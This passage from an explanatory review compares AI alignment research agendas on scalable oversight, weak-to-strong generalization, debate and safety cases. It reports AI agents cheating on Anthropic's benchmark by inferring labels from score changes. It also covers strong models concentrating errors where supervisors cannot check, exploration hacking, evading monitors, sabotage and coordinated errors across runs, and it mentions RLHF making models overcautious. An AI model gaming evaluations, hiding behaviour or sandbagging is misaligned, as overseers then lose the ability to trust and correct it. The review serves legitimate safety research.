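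The survey also draws on *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (2023) by Jan Leike, a co-author of the OpenAI paper. Leike lists several ways to combine the two methods. In one, people judge a set of debates, and developers train their strongest model to extend those judgments to new debates. In another, people compare answers with the help of AI assistants, and the strongest model learns a reward model from the comparisons. Developers could also keep the methods separate by training a system with scalable oversight and using a weak-to-strong reward model only to check it.

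Most of these plans need a strong reward model that stays reliable when another model is trained against it. Leike notes that nobody had yet tested this for reward models trained on weak labels. The later Google DeepMind experiment, in which a model learned to impersonate its judge, shows how such training can go wrong.

Leike is also uneasy about relying on generalization alone, which he calls a "leap of faith". A superhuman model would probably recognise the point beyond which people can no longer check its work, and that is where it would be most likely to turn against them. Leike proposes adding many consistency checks. For instance, a model's answer to a whole problem should match its answers to the parts, and it should answer a question the same way however people phrase it. The aim is to make lying while passing every check require more skill than the model has.

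### Aligner

The Peking University group has its own version of weak-to-strong training. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, with Yaodong Yang as corresponding author, train a small model to correct the answers of a larger one. Given a question *x* and the larger model's answer *y*ₒ, the small model μ writes a corrected answer *y*<sub>c</sub>. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\log \mu(y_c \mid y_o, x)$$

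over a dataset of about 50,000 examples, with corrections by GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators. Before that, the small model practises copying answers unchanged, which helps it learn to leave good ones alone. The developers can then attach it to any model whose answers they can read, without access to that model's parameters.

Ji, Chen and colleagues report that a version of the corrector with seven billion parameters improved helpfulness by 68.9% and harmlessness by 23.8%, averaged over 11 models. Each figure is the percentage of all comparisons in which the corrected answer beat the original, minus the percentage in which it lost. The helpfulness figure comes from tests of empathy and dialogue summarization. On two sets of safety-related questions, helpfulness improved by 21.9%.

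In an appendix, the researchers train larger models on the corrected answers. They try ordinary fine-tuning, RLHF and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

| Model trained | Measure | Fine-tuning | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Helpfulness | +14.0% | −38.9% | −51.3% |
| | Harmlessness | +63.7% | +62.6% | +57.1% |
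| Alpaca2-13B | Helpfulness | +28.4% | +21.6% | −9.6% |
| | Harmlessness | +59.6% | +43.9% | +68.4% |
| Alpaca2-70B | Helpfulness | +8.2% | not reported | not reported |
| | Harmlessness | +61.6% | not reported | not reported |

Fine-tuning on the corrections improved both helpfulness and harmlessness every time. RLHF and DPO made the models safer but often less helpful, because the models became cautious and gave less information. The researchers acknowledge that a model can improve its harmlessness score just by refusing more often.

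The results provide little evidence about superhuman systems. The small corrector learned from people, GPT-4 and a 70-billion-parameter model, so much of its guidance came from supervisors stronger than itself. According to a note on the results, the 70-billion-parameter model was trained on corrections of Alpaca-7B's answers rather than of its own, which were better. GPT-4 and human annotators could judge all the questions. The PGR is also unknown because there was no model trained on correct answers for comparison.

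A more basic limit is that the design assumes correcting an answer takes less ability than writing one, much as debate and task splitting assume that evaluating is easier than doing. Aligner may therefore fail on the tasks for which the survey turns to weak-to-strong generalization.

### Supervisors on unfamiliar ground

The survey treats weak-to-strong generalization as a method of learning from feedback. Its chapter on distribution shift says that training may fail to represent some conditions, including tasks that overseers cannot efficiently evaluate. The survey does not connect the two topics, but they are closely related. People can label easy cases reliably but want the system to be right on hard ones, and going from the labelled cases to the hard ones is a distribution shift.

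The OpenAI experiments don't include this shift, because the small model labelled the same kind of examples it was trained on. A human supervisor may face work that is unfamiliar as well as difficult, as a radiologist does when reading scans from a new type of machine.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained weak image classifiers on ordinary photographs and had them label photographs altered in 19 ways. For 11 of the alterations, the strong model trained on those labels ended up worse than its supervisor. On three datasets with more natural shifts, such as wildlife photographs from new camera locations, plain weak-to-strong training had an average PGR of 2%, compared with about 61% for the same pair of models on ordinary photographs.

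Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors. The strong model first trains only on examples where they all agree. It then adjusts each supervisor's weight as training continues, and usually ends up weighting the best one most, without seeing any correct labels. With three supervisors, average PGR on the shifted images rose to 16%. In a test closer to alignment, supervisors trained to judge helpfulness had to judge harmlessness instead, and RAVEN raised PGR from 22% to 59%.

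Some of these percentages describe small gains. In one result on American medical exam questions, RAVEN achieved a PGR of 43%, but the supervisor scored 25.7% and the ceiling model 27.6%, so the improvement was 0.8 percentage points. The supervisors in the main tests differed only in their random starting points, and Jeon and colleagues doubt that this captures the variety of human experts. If human supervisors share a misconception, starting with the examples they agree on would teach the model that misconception.

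Another approach is to discard the labels that are probably wrong. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to predict from a weak model's internal activity whether the model's answer is correct. They train the network on questions with known answers, then use it to filter the weak model's answers to a different set of questions, keeping only those it rates most likely to be correct. On general-knowledge questions, students trained on the filtered labels did as well as students trained on correct labels, within statistical error, in five of eight pairings, and better in one. In mathematics, the filter worked even with a teacher that solved only 4% of competition problems.

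In chess, the largest student solved 44.1% of test puzzles after training on filtered labels from the weak model and 39.9% after training on correct labels. Most of this advantage came from the choice of puzzles, since the student still solved 43.6% when the researchers kept the selected puzzles but replaced the weak model's moves with the correct ones.

The filter became less reliable when the type of task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. It also needs known answers to related questions. It would be harder to apply to people because developers cannot read a human annotator's internal activity as they can a model's.

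Filtering can also fail if the supervisor's mistakes change from one setting to another. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) calls this supervision drift and studies it in data on living cells. Predictors trained on indirect labels from one cell line worked moderately well on another, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.40. On data from a different time point in the experiment, the correlation for one of the stronger models fell to 0.06. These predictors were not language models, but the risk applies to any filter that learns in one setting which labels to trust.

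### Errors the supervisor cannot see

In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied where a strong model makes errors. The team, from Renmin University of China and Tencent, does not include Yaodong Yang. They used weak models to train stronger ones to prefer harmless answers, then added a conflicting goal. In one version, training directly rewarded some harmful choices. In the more realistic version, the strong model also learned from examples of helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness.

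The conflict caused the strong model to get some cases wrong that it would otherwise have got right. The researchers counted how many of these were cases that the strong model knew and the weak model did not. A model "knew" a case if, after training on correct labels, it gave the right answer at least 75% confidence. They call the resulting share the deception score:

deception score = new errors on cases known only to the strong model / all new errors

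If the conflicting goal causes 100 new errors and 40 are on cases the strong model knows but its supervisor does not, the score is 0.4. In the reward modeling tests, scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 with the weakest supervisor. Scores rose as the gap between the models grew. Part of the rise is automatic, because a stronger model knows more cases that its supervisor does not, but the score grew faster than the number of those cases. Putting an intermediate model between the two lowered the score somewhat. Training only on labels that were correct and confident did not help.

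Yang and colleagues suspect that strong models detect what their supervisors don't know and sacrifice accuracy in those areas. The score measures only where errors occur, so it can't show whether they are intentional. The same errors could arise without intent. The supervisor's labels are least informative on cases it doesn't know, so the strong model would learn the goal less firmly there, and a conflicting goal would overturn those answers first.

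Under either explanation, a supervisor who inspects the cases it understands will find fewer errors than the model makes, and the experiments suggest that this gap widens as the model becomes more capable.

### AI agents as researchers

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an attempt to have AI agents improve weak-to-strong training. The weak teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 hours in total, and shared their findings on a forum. They reached a PGR of 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

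*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a technical report by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, explains some of the methods. One, with a PGR of 0.93, searches the student's internal activity for a signal of truth and gives more weight to examples where that signal agrees with the teacher. It then rewards the student for keeping the same preference when the two answers swap places. Methods like this rely heavily on what the student already knows, so the scores do not measure how much a student can learn from a weak teacher alone.

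The agents' best method also worked on mathematics, with a PGR of 0.94. It worked less well on code, where its PGR of 0.47 was still twice the human baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code. Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, and the gain was half a point, which could be due to chance. Anthropic calls this method the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. They suspect they failed to get a clear enough signal from the larger model.

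The agents also found ways to cheat. On mathematics, one ignored the teacher and had the student choose the most common answer, which was usually right. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others changed one test answer at a time and worked out the correct label from the change in their score. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. The agents could also submit as many attempts as they liked, so even honest work was partly fitted to the test questions, which makes the results on mathematics and code better evidence than the 0.97.

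The agents had a score to improve because Anthropic had the correct labels. Wen and colleagues hope that methods found this way will help train AI systems to evaluate research that has no such score. The methods would then have to work on tasks where their PGR can't be measured. The results on code and Claude Sonnet 4 show that they do not yet transfer reliably even when it can be measured.

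## How the survey compares with Western research agendas

Ji and colleagues aim to cover "almost all major research agendas" in their survey, so a method's inclusion is not a recommendation. A research agenda, by contrast, selects the methods its authors want to devote staff and computing power to. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) list the survey among earlier literature reviews and explain that their own paper covers only what they consider most important for a frontier AI company.

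The survey also has close ties to Western research. Most of its oversight methods come from Western laboratories and universities. Some of its co-authors worked at British and American universities, and the acknowledgments thank David Krueger, Stephen Casper, Anca Dragan and others for comments. Dragan is also the last-named author of the Google DeepMind paper. Because the survey and the agendas draw on many of the same papers, agreement between them is weak evidence that a method is sound.

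### OpenAI's automated alignment researcher

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. The team mainly planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then use vast computing power to run it at scale and have it work out how to align stronger systems. They would train this first automated researcher using scalable oversight and generalization from weak supervision. Ji and colleagues mention the plan in their introduction as a potential solution, but do not assess it there.

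Leike explained the reasoning to Filan, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a podcast interview. He wanted to automate 99% or even 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research. If people's time is the bottleneck and AI takes over a share *a* of their work, output grows by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-a}$$

Automating 90% of the work gives ten times the output, 99% gives a hundred times and 99.9% a thousand times, so most of the benefit comes from the last few tasks. Leike expected the AI industry to automate writing and running experiments anyway. His team would concentrate on harder tasks, such as deciding which experiments would improve scalable oversight.

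Filan objected that an automated alignment researcher would need to be creative, plan towards goals and understand misalignment in detail, and that a system with all those abilities might itself be dangerous. He also asked what would be left for it to solve if developers already knew how to align it. Leike answered that aligning superintelligence would still be much harder, since such a system would do far more than research and people would want stronger assurance than tests can give. He added that the automated researcher could work on small, self-contained tasks without pursuing long-term goals, and that developers could accept a less capable but safer version because it would not have to compete with commercial products.

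Filan doubted that small tasks would be enough, because choosing the next project requires a view of the whole problem. Leike suggested putting the broader goals in the prompt and having people rate whether a proposed direction looks good. But those raters would have to tell a good research direction from one that merely sounds good, which is the problem scalable oversight is supposed to solve.

OpenAI set a demanding standard of evidence by requiring the team to convince the machine learning and safety community that it had solved the problem. The team planned to automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside the model. It also planned to train misaligned models on purpose, to check that its methods detected the worst kinds of misalignment.

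The team lasted less than a year. OpenAI had promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. Citing about six anonymous sources, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received anything close to that. One source said that nobody had defined whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or a small amount followed by most of it in the fourth year. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and the company moved the rest of the team, which had about 25 people, to other work. The team published its weak-to-strong experiments but never tried the larger plan with the promised resources, so its end is weak evidence about whether the plan could have worked.

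OpenAI still wants to automate research. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and expects that such a system could also work on alignment. That target is later than the original deadline for solving the whole alignment problem, which was mid-2027.

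Progress has been uneven, roughly as Leike expected. By August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, but high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. People also stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI acknowledges that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors, while keeping those systems aligned. According to its job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment Oversight*, it has a team for supervising more intelligent systems, which also builds monitoring tools for the company's current coding agents.

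### Google DeepMind's amplified oversight

Shah and colleagues use the term "amplified oversight" for much the same thing as scalable oversight, but they define its target more precisely. Feedback on an AI system's answer should be as good as the feedback of a person who understood all the system's reasons for the answer and had unlimited ability to reflect on it. A second AI system can help people give better feedback. For example, an expert would need a very long time to check a contract of several thousand pages, but if a second AI system points out a flaw in a few lines, the expert can quickly judge those lines.

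They rely mainly on debate, and are more hopeful about it than about weak-to-strong generalization because they can use theory to study parts of it before superhuman systems exist. For weak-to-strong generalization, they see no good theory of how to design training so that a strong model generalizes from flawed labels as intended. They also differ from OpenAI on automation, which they regard as a way to speed up alignment research rather than its primary aim.

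Shah and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses of their approach. First, some good decisions rest on statistical patterns that nobody can put into words, drawn from a large body of data, so an honest debater might lose while defending one. Second, even when a debate reduces a hard question to a simple one, people can make systematic mistakes on the simple one, such as preferring longer answers or answers they already agree with. Developers could try to model and correct for these biases, but as with CIRL, they would then need an accurate account of human error.

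Because oversight may fail, Google DeepMind plans a second line of defence that treats the model as an untrusted insider. Developers limit what the model can access and monitor what it does, using monitors that use little compute to pass suspicious cases to more capable ones. Shah and colleagues warn that training against such a monitor could teach the model to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up. This complicates the survey's alignment cycle, in which evaluation results shape the next round of training. If developers train directly on what an evaluation finds, the next evaluation may make the model look better aligned than it is.

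The evidence Shah and colleagues would accept takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. They distinguish four kinds:

- Inability: the system could not cause severe harm even if it tried.
- Supervision: if it tried, people or monitors would notice in time to prevent the harm.
- Incentives: the training process rewards the intended goal, so the system should pursue it.
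- Understanding: researchers know the model's inner workings well enough to certify that its outputs are safe.

In April 2025 they thought that arguments from inability were still appropriate but might soon stop applying, and that arguments from understanding were far off. Debate mainly supports an argument from incentives. The hardest part of that argument is distribution shift, because nobody knows how to show that training has covered the situations a system will encounter in use.

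The paper calls for experiments on debate under realistic conditions. Google DeepMind ran one in 2026, with a critic in mathematics training, and the result was mildly favourable.

### The UK institute's safety case for debate

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, also pursues debate. It starts from the argument a company would have to make before using a dangerous system, and looks for gaps in that argument. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman agent for AI research. The agent might sabotage the research, for instance by inventing results. It therefore works in a data centre with no outside connection for a fixed period. In 12 hours, for example, it might do one or two weeks' worth of human work. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the developers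 reset the data centre.

To argue that this is safe, the company has to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game almost as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps that share small.
4. The setting can tolerate that many mistakes.

The largest gap in the first claim is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training cannot reinforce it. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. One proposed check is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably not holding back. Buhl and colleagues do not claim to have a reliable method yet.

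The second claim relies on prover-estimator debate, with its requirement that arguments be stable. The third and fourth depend on how much damage a single decision can do. Let ρ be the largest loss from one decision, *k* the delay before retraining, *T* the number of decisions and ε′ the share of cases in which a fully trained agent still errs. Compared with an aligned system, the total loss is at most of the order of

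$$\rho k \sqrt{T} + \rho\, \varepsilon' T$$

Dividing by *T* gives the average loss per decision. The first term then shrinks as decisions accumulate, while the second stays at ρε′ however long training continues. The company can reduce that remaining loss only by making errors rarer or less harmful. The argument therefore covers only low-stakes settings, where a disaster would take many bad actions.

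The chance of many bad actions occurring together depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1%, and sabotage requires ten bad actions. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in one run is roughly one in nine million. But over 100 runs the same error rate allows about 100 bad actions, and an agent that could choose when to err might put ten of them into a single run. UK AISI's alignment team recognises this problem in its May 2025 research agenda, which notes that learning theory treats the remaining failures as random, while an advanced model might control them. Resetting the data centre makes it harder to coordinate across runs, though Buhl and colleagues concede that copies of the same model might manage it without communicating.

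The team chose honesty as its first target because it is easier to define and check than other aspects of alignment, and because an honest system could warn people about the effects of a plan. It wants proofs that a training method produces honesty given enough data, training time and model capacity, and evidence that real training comes close to this ideal. It doubts that experiments on current models would be enough without such theory. In one test it proposes, a red team trains bad goals into a model. Researchers who don't know how the red team did this then apply the alignment method and measure how much of the bad behaviour remains.

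Buhl and colleagues conclude that the overall argument is "not strong with current techniques". The proof for prover-estimator debate has since appeared, but it does not cover exploration hacking. UK AISI lists debate among the methods it wants researchers to improve. In 2025 the Alignment Fund, a joint effort by UK AISI and other funders, awarded grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Resolution has received $160 million from Coefficient Giving for rigorous alignment research, according to a post listed by Pfau, a co-author of the safety case.

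### Breadth against focus

| | Survey | OpenAI, 2023 | Google DeepMind, 2025 | UK AISI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods of oversight | AI feedback, IDA, RRM, debate, CIRL | AI help with evaluation, in several forms | Critiques, debate, IDA, RRM | Mainly debate |
| Preferred bet | None | Automated alignment researcher | Debate | Debate that trains honesty |
| Ethics and social values | One of four objectives | Work for other teams | Technical work aims to follow whatever policy the designers set | Leaves out questions that need value judgments |
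| Governance | One of four parts of alignment | Necessary, but not the team's task | At least as important as technical work, but outside the paper | Safety cases that companies could present |
| Models available | Open models and GPT-4's answers, in the group's *Aligner* experiments | Its own | Its own | Companies' models, for testing |

The disagreement about CIRL comes from the definition of oversight. Leike told Filan that scalable oversight means using AI to help people evaluate difficult tasks, which would exclude CIRL.

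Ji and colleagues defend their breadth by arguing that competing lines of research exchange ideas and make up for one another's gaps. They also expect some older problems to matter less as machine learning changes, and urge researchers to look for new ones. The disadvantage of this breadth is that a funder or laboratory cannot learn from the survey what to do first. The Western agendas do set priorities, but they rely on some of the same unproven ideas. If no one finds a practical answer to obfuscated arguments, both Google DeepMind and the UK institute will lose much of the case for their preferred method. Buhl and colleagues expect that their argument could apply to a better protocol if someone finds one.

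Access to models affects which claims a group can test. OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments needed models of many sizes from the GPT-4 family, which outsiders did not have. Much of this work is now possible with open models, as Anthropic's automated researchers showed. However, the method Anthropic tried on Claude Sonnet 4 gave no clear improvement, and a group with only open models could not have discovered that. UK AISI has more access than such a group but less than the labs. It tested the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, but testing a finished model does not show how training with debate would have changed it.

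The agendas leave out ethics and governance partly to make the technical problem manageable. Buhl and colleagues restrict their agent to conceptual and experimental questions in AI research because they expect people to be less biased about them. These questions also tend to have right answers, as did the questions in the debate experiments with human and AI judges. Those experiments therefore provide little evidence about how well debate would work on questions with no answer key, such as what makes a tax fair or a death good. Ji and colleagues include such questions in alignment, so they have to ask whose judgment should count.

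### Assurance tools and whose values to use

The survey's conclusion names three main challenges. One is learning what people want from richer feedback, and the other two concern assurance and values.

In assurance, Ji and colleagues worry most about deceptive alignment, in which a system usually pursues the intended goals but pursues others when it gets the chance. They point to findings from 2024 that fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training failed to remove certain deceptive behaviours and backdoors, which are hidden responses to a trigger. Such training can give developers a false sense of safety. In the 2024 text they considered the available tools unreliable, partly because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts and partly because interpretability methods were hard to apply to large models. They also want ways to trace text to the AI system that wrote it, in case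 someone uses the system for cyberattacks or misinformation.

The Western agendas offer a way to test such tools. OpenAI's plan to train misaligned models and the UK institute's red-team exercise both involve building systems whose faults somebody knows in advance. A tool that misses these planted faults is inadequate, but one that finds them might still miss faults that arose on their own.

The question about values arises because developers using RLHF usually treat feedback as if it came from a single person, even though people disagree about contentious issues. One remedy is democratic input, in which developers combine the judgments of a representative sample of people into a policy. Ji and colleagues see two obstacles. About a third of the world's population has no internet access, which makes a representative sample hard to obtain. People also become worse judges once an AI system reasons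 better than they do. Better sampling would not help with this second obstacle, because even a representative panel could accept a false proof that looks convincing.

They therefore also discuss general principles that depend less on people judging every answer. Moral consistency means treating similar cases alike. Moral reflection means working out what people would value if they thought further, and moral progress extends this to changes in values over time. But a system could apply a cruel rule to everyone equally and still be consistent, and it can learn from moral progress only if someone decides which past changes were improvements.

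Shah and colleagues divide the work differently. They want techniques that can align a system to any chosen policy, which would let governments regulate systems by standards that are hard to state precisely. Engineers could then proceed without settling moral disputes. But if a policy requires a system to be fair, the people giving feedback still have to judge whether its answers are fair, so they face the same disputes.

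### Other Chinese proposals

Chinese researchers take different approaches to superalignment. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), by a team led from Tsinghua University, stays close to OpenAI's programme. It defines superalignment as learning at scale from labels that contain errors because the task is too hard for human experts. In its framework, an attacker model writes questions that expose a learner model's weaknesses, a critic model comments on the learner's answers, and the learner uses the comments to improve. People supervise only a small share of cases. However, the critic may share the learner's blind spots, and its errors would then follow a pattern that the learner could copy, as in OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments.

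*Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao et al., 2025) rejects part of OpenAI's premise. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the work, and its 16 authors include Yaodong Yang and Boyuan Chen, who both co-wrote the survey. The paper argues that scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization have "fundamental flaws" because both impose human values in one direction and give a superintelligent system no clear motive to keep learning from people. This is a much harsher assessment than the survey's, though Yang's co-authorship does not show how far he personally agrees with it.

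Zeng and colleagues would keep human oversight, with people making the final decisions, but would also give AI systems self-awareness and empathy from an early stage, so that they care about people of their own accord. Human and AI values would then change together. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that a system that understands people's thoughts and feelings could use that understanding to deceive them. Developers would therefore have to distinguish real concern for people from a good imitation, and the two could look the same in training.
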